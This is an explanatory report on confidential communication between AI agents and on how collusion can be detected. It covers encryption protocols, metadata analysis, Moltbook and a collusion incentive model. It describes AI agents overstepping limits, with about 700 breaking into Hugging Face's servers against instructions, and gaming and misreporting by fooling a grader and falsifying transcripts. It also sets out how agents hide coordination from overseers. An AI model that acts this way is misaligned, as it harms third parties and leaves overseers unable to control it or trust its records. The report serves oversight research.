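# Confidential channels between AI agents and the detection of collusion

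## What is being claimed: agents, overseers and the things a channel can hide

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can send messages and use tools. Companies and private users have begun to let their agents deal with other people's agents. Like most web traffic, the agents' messages are usually encrypted, so anyone who intercepts them cannot read them. Encryption protects passwords, trade secrets and customers' records, but it would also hide coordination between agents against the people they work for. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formal account of agents that hide their coordination from a supervisor. The concern now draws on cryptography, the economics of cartels and experiments with language models.

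### One purchase, several agents

An ordinary purchase illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a company that wants to buy server hardware. Its purchasing agent negotiates in an online marketplace with several suppliers, each of which has its own sales agent. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, so the buying company is the purchasing agent's principal and each supplier is its sales agent's principal.

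An overseer is whoever has the job of noticing misconduct by agents. In the marketplace, that could be the buyer's own staff, the platform's operator, the developer of the underlying model, a competition authority, or a monitoring program that works for any of them. They see different things. The buyer can read its own agent's log but not the suppliers' logs. The operator sees every bid but may see none of the messages two sales agents exchange elsewhere.

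According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article from July, agents already negotiate supplier contracts and process purchases. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, describe more limited use in the same months. They found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from documents or answering customers' queries. Consumers' own agents were starting to turn up as "users" of those services. Negotiations with agents on every side were therefore possible in mid-2026 but still unusual.

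### Collusion, cooperation and plain misconduct

Collusion between agents is coordination that works against the interests or rules of a principal, or of the system in which the agents act. Researchers broadly agree on that core but disagree about what else to require. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in ordinary usage the word suggests secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, usually in breach of a law or an ethical standard. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) includes secrecy in its definition. Motwani and colleagues do not require it. In their definition, agents collude when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, and they collude secretly when they also disguise the exchange as innocent talk.

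Intent is harder to handle, because nobody knows exactly what it would mean for a pricing program to intend a cartel. In 2023, Foxabbott and co-authors proposed a definition based only on payoffs. They left out intent and secrecy on the ground that the victims suffer the same harm either way. Let π be the agents' ordinary joint behaviour, π′ an altered joint behaviour, and *U* an agent's payoff. Then π′ is collusive if *U*(π′) > *U*(π) for each of at least two colluders and *U*(π′) < *U*(π) for every victim.

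Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, think that even this assumes too much, since language models may have no coherent payoffs. They cite an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but no agent ended up worse off and none was obviously better off. The paper's own definition requires that the agents communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions, and that they then did something the system's operator counts as harmful. Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the harmful act would not have happened without the message, but they leave this out because an overseer can seldom rerun events. As a result,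 two sales agents that exchanged notes about delivery dates, and then each cheated for reasons of its own, could be classed as colluders.

Legitimate cooperation can look much like collusion from outside. A purchasing agent and a sales agent that agree on a price have coordinated, as their principals intended. Two sales agents may legitimately submit a joint bid because neither supplier can fill the order alone, provided the buyer knows and the marketplace permits it. If the same two agents divide the order between them while pretending to compete, they have rigged the bidding. The agents' messages might be nearly identical in both cases, so an overseer who reads them also has to know the rules and what the other parties believed.

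Collusion also needs at least two agents. A sales agent that claims to have stock it lacks is deceiving the buyer alone. Reid and colleagues describe a server purchase in which the buying company cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the talks. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. This is an unauthorised purchase by one badly designed agent, and reading the suppliers' messages would not have prevented it. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish collusion from two failures of cooperation, which are miscoordination between agents with the same goal and conflict between agents with different goals. In collusion, the agents cooperate successfully when someone has good reason to want them not to.

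### Four things to hide

An overseer may not know what a message between two agents said, that it was sent, who the parties were, or what effects it had. People who speak loosely of "secret" communication tend to conflate these, but the available techniques differ a good deal in which of them they conceal.

Encryption conceals the content of a message. Software scrambles and unscrambles the message using keys, which are long numbers. In symmetric encryption, both parties use the same secret key, so they must first find a private way to agree on it. In public-key encryption, each party generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. Two agents that have never met can therefore set up a private channel over a network that everybody watches, without first sharing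 a secret. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describe this kind of key agreement as the basis of the standard that secures ordinary web traffic. That standard protects a message on its way to a server, which can then read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating endpoints can unscramble the message, so servers in between cannot read it.

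Even then, the server in between has access to each message's metadata, such as its sender, recipient, time and length. An encrypted line is thus a confidential channel, meaning that outsiders know it exists but cannot read what passes through it. A covert channel is one whose existence is hidden, usually by steganography, which is the hiding of a message inside other content that looks ordinary. Reid and colleagues note that a message can be hidden in the size or timing of a bid as well as in text.

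Tacit coordination involves no messages, so decryption would not help an overseer detect it. Each sales agent watches the others' prices, finds that rivals match every cut and often follow every rise, and stops cutting. Prices then settle above the competitive level.

| | Content | Fact that messages passed | Identity of the parties | Effect on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable channel | visible | visible | visible, if each account belongs to one agent | visible |
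| End-to-end encryption | hidden | visible | usually visible in the metadata | visible |
| Steganography | hidden | hidden; only the innocent cover message shows | the parties to the cover message are visible | visible |
| Tacit coordination | no message exists | no message exists | the sellers are visible, but not which of them coordinate | visible, but easy to mistake for independent decisions |
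| Shared or borrowed accounts | visible | visible | hidden | visible, but hard to trace to an agent |

The last row describes a common situation that requires no cunning. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most companies let their agents log in with the credentials of an employee or an existing software service. The record then shows the employee's or service's account, and once agents delegate work to other agents, it may be impossible to tell which agent did what.

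None of these techniques conceals the effects of collusion, such as a buyer overpaying. But agents can sometimes tamper with the evidence. Santos Paulo (2026) recounts in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to redact and edit their activity logs so that they would seem to have followed the rules.

All four kinds of hiding are relative to an observer. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents in a competitive game could agree to open a private line. If both consented, each received its partner's latest message in addition to its usual observations, while the other players' observations did not change. Both the content and the existence of the messages were hidden from the other players, but not from the researchers who ran the game. Motwani and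 colleagues' model makes the same point by distinguishing a monitor that reads every channel from one that can also inspect each agent's internal state. The agents in this model may encrypt their messages only if the monitor can decrypt them, so they have to use steganography to communicate secretly. If that condition fails, a monitor that only reads channels learns nothing from the text, but one with access to the agents can still inspect what they had before they encrypted it.

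### One principal or many

Who may reasonably expect that kind of access depends on whose agents they are.

Sometimes a single organisation runs all the agents. It can set their permissions, log whatever it likes and, if they encrypt their messages to one another, keep a copy of the keys. Collusion here means a group of agents working against the principal they all share. The Hugging Face incident is the most prominent example. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but by Santos Paulo's account, 1,206 of them found a shared message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages within a week and organised a scheme to cheat on their tasks, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

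Agents with the same owner can still have different goals. *Colosseum* (2026) studies nominally cooperative systems that stop being fully cooperative when some agents have hidden objectives, such as ones that training has left in the model's weights. Hammond and colleagues add that the agents need not be in conflict with one another, since they may share the wrong goal.

A second case from 2026 suggests that readable channels can be a problem too. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The posts were on the public internet, where anyone could read them. The agents had used a small German volunteer wiki to share answers and ways around the restrictions on them.

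In the marketplace, each agent has a different principal, and confidentiality is part of its job. The purchasing agent must keep its spending ceiling from the sellers, and the suppliers must keep their costs and customer lists from one another. No party has an obvious claim to read everything. Reid and colleagues divide such settings into those where participants have agreed to common rules, such as a marketplace with terms of participation, and open environments, where there is no central authority and an agent may know nothing about its counterpart.

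The victims also differ. If a purchasing agent steers the order to a favoured supplier at an inflated price, it betrays its own principal, who has a strong reason to investigate. Reid and colleagues observe that when sales agents collude to keep prices high, the organisation deploying them typically gains, while the collusion harms consumers and the integrity of the market. A supplier therefore has little motive to look for such collusion, and the task falls to the marketplace or a regulator, which have less access to the agents than the supplier does.

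### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place, the worry about confidential channels comes to this:

1. Agents will have channels that their overseers cannot read.
2. Some agents will coordinate against their principals.
3. Cryptographic tools remove obstacles that have limited human conspiracies.
4. Without readable messages, other means of detection fall short.
5. Overseers should therefore preserve some ability to monitor.

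Premises 1 to 4 are empirical. Whether overseers will face unreadable channels depends on which protocols companies adopt and who holds the keys. Incidents and experiments provide evidence on whether agents coordinate against their principals, though that phrase only loosely describes a cartel of sales agents that cheats the buyer and pleases its own principals.

The claim about cryptographic tools is partly mathematical. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret, or lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. Whether a lack of such tools used to hold conspirators back is an empirical question, and the best place to look for an answer is the evidence on cartels. The answer also matters for defence. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adapting measures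 developed against human collusion, but a measure that relies on the difficulties human conspirators face may be less effective if agents do not face them.

The premise about detection assumes that readable messages would reveal the coordination. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues doubt this, warning that coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even to an observer who sees every message. To the extent that they are right, an overseer loses less to encryption than the premise suggests, because the plain text would not have revealed much, and must rely more on other means of detection whether or not anyone encrypts.

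Premise 5 is a value judgement, and the "therefore" in it does not follow from the other four alone. Someone could accept all four and still hold that routine access to business and private correspondence does more damage than the collusion it would expose. The wording is also vague, because a marketplace that records which agents wrote to each other has kept some ability to monitor, and so has a state that forbids agents to encrypt at all. Far more people would object to the ban than to the record, so the disagreement is mostly about how much access an overseer should have, and on what grounds.

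## Encrypted messaging between agents: what it hides, from whom, and why it is wanted

Whether overseers will be able to read agents' messages depends on the protocols that companies adopt. As of late 2026, Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents from different makers, appears to have the broadest backing. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) counts more than 150 supporting organisations and reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (August 2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

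Both announcements come from organisations that host A2A, and neither gives the number of messages that agents exchange. They seem to conflict with Reid and colleagues' finding that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. The announcements and the finding may both be accurate, since a company can easily support a standard without using it.

### One message, three arrangements

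Suppose the purchasing agent in the server example offers $9,000 to a supplier's sales agent. Under A2A, each agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's card, opens a connection to the address on it and sends the offer.

The A2A project requires HTTPS for all communication in production. HTTPS encrypts web traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects a message only to the end of one connection. An offer may cross several connections, and a machine at the end of each one decrypts it and passes it on. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) lists who can read the full text at these points: the operator of a gateway or message broker, the hosting provider, and the platform that runs either agent. Some companies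 put a gateway there on purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts one, agentgateway, which manages routing, policy and monitoring at the edge of a company's agent systems. Someone who only taps the network sees the two addresses and each message's time, length and direction, but not the $9,000 in the offer.

End-to-end encryption stops the machines that relay a message from reading it. The leading standard for encrypting group conversations this way is Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. The MLS working group designed it for groups of two or more. In Chapman's version for agents, each agent keeps a private key and publishes a small package of matching public data. The purchasing agent fetches the sales agent's package, creates a group of two and sends a welcome message that lets the sales agent work out the group's keys. Only members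 can then decrypt the group's messages. The keys change whenever a member joins or leaves, so a former member cannot read later messages. Beurdouche and co-authors describe two further properties of MLS. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read old messages, and post-compromise security means that the group can lock the thief out again by renewing its keys.

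Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM) is a delivery network for agents that can use MLS. It comes from AGNTCY, a project that engineers at Cisco started and contributed to the Linux Foundation. AGNTCY (2026) explained in February that A2A can run on top of SLIM, which lets agents receive messages while staying behind a company's firewall. Messages pass through routing nodes, servers that forward them according to the names they carry. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) lists what a node can see when MLS is on: the encrypted text and a header with the source and destination names, a session number and forwarding data. The names are readable and give the organisation, namespace, service and instance. A node's operator could therefore learn that one company's procurement service had written to another company's sales service,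 and when.

MLS is optional in SLIM, though, and without it the operators of the routing nodes can read the offer too. The 2 November 2026 version of the specification is a draft that its four authors submitted as individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Chapman's proposal to add MLS to A2A as an extension has the same status. In late 2026, agent developers can have end-to-end encryption, but they have to choose it, since plain A2A lets anyone who runs a gateway read the text.

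Neither arrangement protects the offer once it arrives. A language model cannot negotiate over encrypted text, so software at the receiving end has to decrypt the message and put it into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its reply. If the supplier rents its computers, its cloud provider may be able to read it there. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey of confidential computing for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi point out that a provider controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, and can therefore read the context and the model's weights in plain text, whatever protections the application has.

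Trusted hardware is meant to close this gap by providing a protected area of the processor that shields running code and data even from the machine's owner. Before the purchasing agent sends its offer, it can ask the remote machine for an attestation, a cryptographic statement that the expected program is running inside a genuine protected area with known firmware and security updates. The agent sends the offer if the statement checks out and can refuse if it doesn't. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor on which a large model runs.

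Agents are harder to enclose than single calls to a model because they use tools. In the designs that Forough and colleagues review, outside storage, web services and other tools lie wholly or partly beyond the protected boundary. A sales agent that saves the offer in an ordinary customer database has taken it out of the enclosure. Chains of agents add another difficulty because each agent may run on different hardware, and nobody has settled how to attest the whole chain. Forough and colleagues conclude that several of the parts are ready for targeted use, but that no established framework yet combines them for agents. They also cite a 2025 industry survey, not limited to agents, in which 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing but only 18% had it in production.

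The table shows what different observers learn about the offer. The last column assumes that both agents use MLS and run entirely inside trusted hardware.

| Observer | A2A over HTTPS | With MLS | With MLS and trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tapping the network | addresses, times, lengths | addresses, times, lengths | addresses, times, lengths |
| Operator of a gateway or routing node | full text, if the TLS connection ends there | names or addresses, times, lengths | names or addresses, times, lengths |
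| Cloud provider that hosts an agent | full text | full text, once the agent's software has unscrambled it | times and lengths, plus whatever the agent sends to outside tools unprotected |
| An agent's own principal | full text | full text | full text, if the enclosed program provides it |

### How much the metadata gives away

Every column leaves the metadata exposed. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, measured how much an observer could make of it. The paper assumes perfect encryption of the content, so that an observer has only this record of each message *m*:

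obs(*m*) = (source, destination, time, length, direction)

Over many messages, such records form a communication graph, a map of which agents deal with which others, how often and with what timing. Dangol took the official sample agents for A2A, connected them to models from OpenAI and Google, and had them carry out nine kinds of task. A classifier that had only the records, without any labels for what each agent does, identified the kind of task 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It was right 37% of the time after the first three tenths of a task and reached 67% after the first four tenths.

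An observer may not need to watch the whole internet, which few parties can do. Dangol also crawled the public registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the companion standard that connects agents to tools, and found 1,424 distinct endpoints. Traffic to 42% of them passed through one company, Cloudflare, and traffic to 75% passed through Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. Each company sees the traffic it carries to these services, but not everything else their users do. Dangol treats the figures as indicative because the registry changes fast and is partly experimental.

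This means that a marketplace or regulator without keys can still learn something from encrypted traffic, provided that somebody keeps the records. But the classifier had been trained on labelled examples of the same nine kinds of task, and it lost its advantage on combinations of steps that were missing from its training. Agents that devise a new scheme might produce such a combination. The kind of task is also not a reliable sign of whether it is legitimate, since a permitted joint bid and a rigged one might produce much the same pattern of messages.

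The same visibility can hurt honest principals. In Dangol's live test, an adversary that saw only metadata recognised a task from its opening moves and launched a competing action before the task was complete. The adversary won nearly every contested round. Someone who watched a company's agents contact three server suppliers in a row might buy up the stock first. Dangol therefore argues for hiding the graph as well as the text, and found that changing the agents' identifiers or evening out the size and timing of their messages did too little alone, but doing both reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Existing networks that hide metadata well tend to be slow, and A2A's usual ways of authenticating an agent assume a lasting identity. Metadata is therefore likely to remain available for some time, although people with good reasons are working to reduce it.

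### Why honest principals want closed channels

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, gives an example from lending. An agent handling a loan application needs the applicant's credit score, which another agent can supply. The request passes through three intermediate agents, which only have to find the right source and relay the answer. Without encryption, all three can read the score. This matters even if none of them is malicious, because an agent may store what it has seen, repeat it in another conversation or pass it to a tool. If the score is encrypted, they can still relay it, but only the requesting agent can read it.

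AgentCrypt, the system the paper describes, has three levels of protection. At Level 1, agents exchange plain text, which is good enough for a chatbot that answers questions about products. Level 2 covers data retrieval. Each database entry carries a policy stating who may read it, and a program outside the agent's control encrypts the entry accordingly before the agent gets it. In an example from Karthikeyan and colleagues, a personnel agent asks for the salary of an employee called Aron on behalf of Aron's manager, Alice. The assistant agent confuses the names and fetches Aaron's record. The program has encrypted that record for Aaron's manager, so Alice cannot open it and Aaron's salary stays private.

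At Level 3 an agent may also compute with private data. By default, only someone entitled to see every input may read the result, because even a result that contains only data a person may see can reveal data they may not. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She requests a computation that returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but from which one she gets she can infer whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. The rule therefore bars her from reading the result. Administrators can approve looser rules for particular computations that produce harmless statistics, such as industry averages. An agent can then tell a company how it compares with its competitors without revealing any competitor's figures.

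Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on 914 artificial scenarios, including impersonation and attempts to smuggle instructions to an agent. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of them, and privacy held in all of them. The privacy result is not very surprising, because the language model never decides whether to encrypt. It also depends on somebody having attached the right policy to the data. Such a guarantee is still valuable to a hospital or a bank, where even rare leaks of records break the law.

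Parties to a negotiation have to keep commercial secrets from the marketplace, cloud companies and rivals' gateways as well as from each other. Chapman observes that agents increasingly represent independent parties, such as two businesses or a citizen and a public body, and that protecting each connection separately is not enough for them. The European Union's data protection law adds a legal reason for confidentiality. It requires companies to collect personal data only for stated purposes and to keep it no longer than necessary, and every intermediary with a readable copy makes compliance harder to ensure.

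Cryptography also protects messages from people who would alter them or forge their origin. Chapman warns that anyone who controls a web address can publish an unsigned agent card there and claim that it belongs to any agent. A buyer's agent might then negotiate with an impostor and pay it. Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let the reader check who issued them. Chapman proposes signing the agents' individual statements too, and having receivers reject any they have already accepted. Otherwise someone could capture a genuine payment order and submit it again.

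Signatures of this kind may help an investigator more than an open channel would. A gateway's log shows what passed through the gateway only if the operator kept the log and did not alter it. An investigator can check a signed offer after the conversation has ended, even if the company that issued it has closed. But the investigator still has to get a copy from one of the parties, and signatures would also help misbehaving agents recognise one another.

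Encryption does not make the recipient trustworthy. Chapman's messages carry a signed purpose and an expiry date, but a receiver that decrypts one can ignore both. Forough and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant hand over sensitive data without any action by the user. The assistant had legitimate access to that data, so an encrypted channel would have carried the stolen material just as well.

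### Moltbook: agents that seemed to ask for privacy

Many people first heard of encrypted messaging between agents through alarming posts on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site on 28 January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. Within days, screenshots spread in which agents complained that humans were watching them and proposed a language or channel of their own. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* reported that some agents had suggested an end-to-end encrypted platform out of human view, and that one claimed to have built it. The site that agent pointed to seemed to be empty.

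Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that two of them led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Brown (2026) adds in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* that the owner of one of the bots that called for a private language was promoting an app for messages between AIs.

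People could easily pose as agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes a database that anyone on the internet could read and alter, and counts about 17,000 humans behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from those under human influence. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post in a steady rhythm, which a person's prompts will disturb. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as under human influence, with the rest unclear. None of six viral themes, which included a mock religion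 and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

Li's evidence is weakest on the talk of secret languages. Li could not classify the account that started it. After a 44-hour shutdown of the site forced all agents to log in again, posts against humanity fell to about a seventh of their former share, which suggests that people had been driving them. Talk of secret languages fell by only about a third, and Li rates its origin as mixed. The method also has problems, since Li writes in one place that the human-run accounts returned first after the shutdown and in another that the autonomous ones did.

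Agents may have written some of the posts about privacy without much prompting. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* accepts that many famous examples were fake but infers from the volume of posts that bots really did write much of the site. That would not show that the agents wanted secrecy. Kahn explains that language models have absorbed a lot of science fiction and many Reddit threads, so a request for a private channel is a likely thing for them to write on a Reddit-like site for bots. The models on Moltbook had also finished training and did not learn from what happened there, so no agent could have discovered through practice that secrecy was useful. Dhruv Batra, who worked on a 2017 Facebook experiment in which negotiating bots drifted into a shorthand that people could not follow, told Kahn that the public was again reading intentions into things with ordinary mechanical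 explanations. However, Kahn thinks it quite likely that agents trained mainly by trial and error, alongside one another, would develop communication that humans struggle to read.

Moltbook therefore provides almost no evidence about agents' motives, in either direction. It is better evidence about people, some of whom were already selling private messaging for agents in January 2026, while others were willing to let an agent interact with strangers. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a June study of the site, attributes the danger to a few malicious humans, who can exploit the trust that many agents place in what they read, often without the knowledge of the agents' owners.

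The episode also strengthens the case for encryption. Moltbook let agents send each other private messages, and the open database exposed thousands of them. According to Platformer, some contained working credentials for OpenAI's services in plain text. The same flaw let outsiders post under any agent's name. End-to-end encryption would have made the messages unreadable to anyone who found the database, and digital signatures would have exposed the forged posts.

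### Closed to outsiders, open at the endpoint

End-to-end encryption protects a message between its endpoints, and a principal normally controls one of them. Encryption by itself therefore does not shut out the agents' own users, as the channel imagined in the viral posts would. The company that runs the purchasing agent can log each message before its software encrypts it and each reply after its software decrypts it. In Chapman's proposal, the agent's software may store the group's keys on its own machine, protected by measures such as file permissions, which the machine's administrator can usually override. A person can also take part openly. In SLIM, a moderator decides who belongs to a group, and AGNTCY describes human operators who watch and intervene through the same channel as the agents, although the routing nodes in between cannot read the messages.

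Trusted hardware complicates this because it can shut out the machine's owner. A principal that chose the program running inside can have it keep a log that only the principal can open, but a company that rents a sealed agent has only the access the supplier built in. AgentCrypt can also leave a principal, such as whoever runs the agents that relay the credit score, with text it cannot read. But AgentCrypt derives all its keys from one master key, so the holder of that key could open everything. Who should be trusted with such keys and logs is a question of governance.

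A principal can also be unable to see a channel for simpler reasons. It may never have turned on logging, or its agent may have opened an account elsewhere and created keys without the principal's knowledge. Access at the endpoint is then possible but of little use, because nobody knows there is anything to look for.

For everyone else, the premise that agents will have unreadable channels largely holds wherever companies adopt end-to-end encryption. If the purchasing agent and a sales agent negotiate over MLS, the buyer can read the whole conversation, but the marketplace can't read any of it. If two sales agents use the same kind of channel to fix their prices, the suppliers are best placed to read the messages, and they stand to profit from the price-fixing.

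## Do agents coordinate against their principals? Incentives and the incidents of 2026

A channel that overseers cannot read does no harm as long as agents use it only for their principals' business. The argument's second premise is that some agents will use it for other purposes, and the posts on Moltbook were too unreliable to settle whether that is true. A simple model of incentives helps explain when an agent would have a reason to collude, and two incidents from 2026 provide evidence of what real agents did.

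### When hiding pays

Motwani and colleagues give an agent an objective that combines a primary goal with a penalty if an overseer catches it colluding. Suppose each of two sales agents in the server purchase would gain 3 more by rigging the bids than by competing honestly. The table shows the payoffs for two sizes of penalty, assuming the overseer always catches open collusion and never catches secret collusion.

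| | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest competition | 0 | 0 |
| Open collusion | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Secret collusion | 3 | 3 |

Secret collusion beats honesty whenever there is any gain, because the agents are never penalized. Honesty beats open collusion only if the penalty exceeds the gain. Raising the penalty from 2 to 5 therefore stops agents that cannot hide their collusion, but it only gives those that can more reason to hide it.

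Hiding can fail. If the overseer catches secret collusion with probability *q*, each agent's expected payoff is 3 − 5*q*, which is better than honesty as long as *q* is below 60%. A penalty of 30 would lower that threshold to 10%. Severe penalties can thus compensate for weak detection, but not for a complete lack of it. An overseer can also try to remove the gain, which would make both kinds of collusion pointless.

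Encryption helps agents in this model only if overseers punish them for the content of their messages. An overseer that bans all messages between agents can enforce the ban without decrypting anything. Sales agents in a marketplace have legitimate reasons to message one another, so the content of their messages matters more.

The model does not show whether real agents find such gains, weigh them in this way, or have the skill to hide their communication. Motwani and colleagues tested that skill in separate experiments with steganography.

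### Twelve hundred agents on one board

The fullest evidence about real agents comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI systems. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

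OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, using one specified security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Many agents had an impossible task because the specified flaw could not give them the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of tasks had this problem, which they had not intended.

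On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place where other agents could see messages and asked for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to Redwood Research, within four hours the agents had found a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them joined projects to fool the grader. A single agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

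The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because the agents were looking for information there about how the grader worked. On 10 July, one of them found valid Hugging Face logins publicly visible online and shared them with the others. Other agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

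The agents feared a grader that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they had worked out on the first night.

### Piecing the events together

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from two collections. The first was a copy of the storage area that contained the board. It held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files. After sorting the marked entries, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

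The second collection consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators could see who wrote a message, who read it, and what the reader did next. They needed this context because the messages were terse and full of jargon. For some time, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a project phase, when it was an agent's name.

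To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. From this they infer that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's traffic. Many transcripts have gaps, so the collection covers a bit over 90% of what those agents did on the board. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30% of the relevant activity.

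The investigators had too much text to read in the time available, so they delegated most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free credits. They acknowledge that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

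Some of the evidence was also unreliable. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to spot. A small part of the agents' communication took place elsewhere and is missing from the copy of the board.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues add that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

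### Why the agents joined in

The agents worked against their principal's instructions, and many wrote that they were doing so. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

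There were exceptions, including an agent quoted in OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. The 90% figure also describes an unrepresentative group, because agents usually found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never reached the board.

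The incentive model fits part of this behaviour well. The agents expected a penalty from the grader, and they worked hard to deceive it. At least a fifth of them expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions. As far as their reasoning shows, they expected no penalty from people, and they rarely wrote about hiding from them. They often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step.

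One agent made the kind of calculation the model describes. It had prepared an experiment that might have helped the others learn more about the grader, but it abandoned the plan after estimating that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling its own task.

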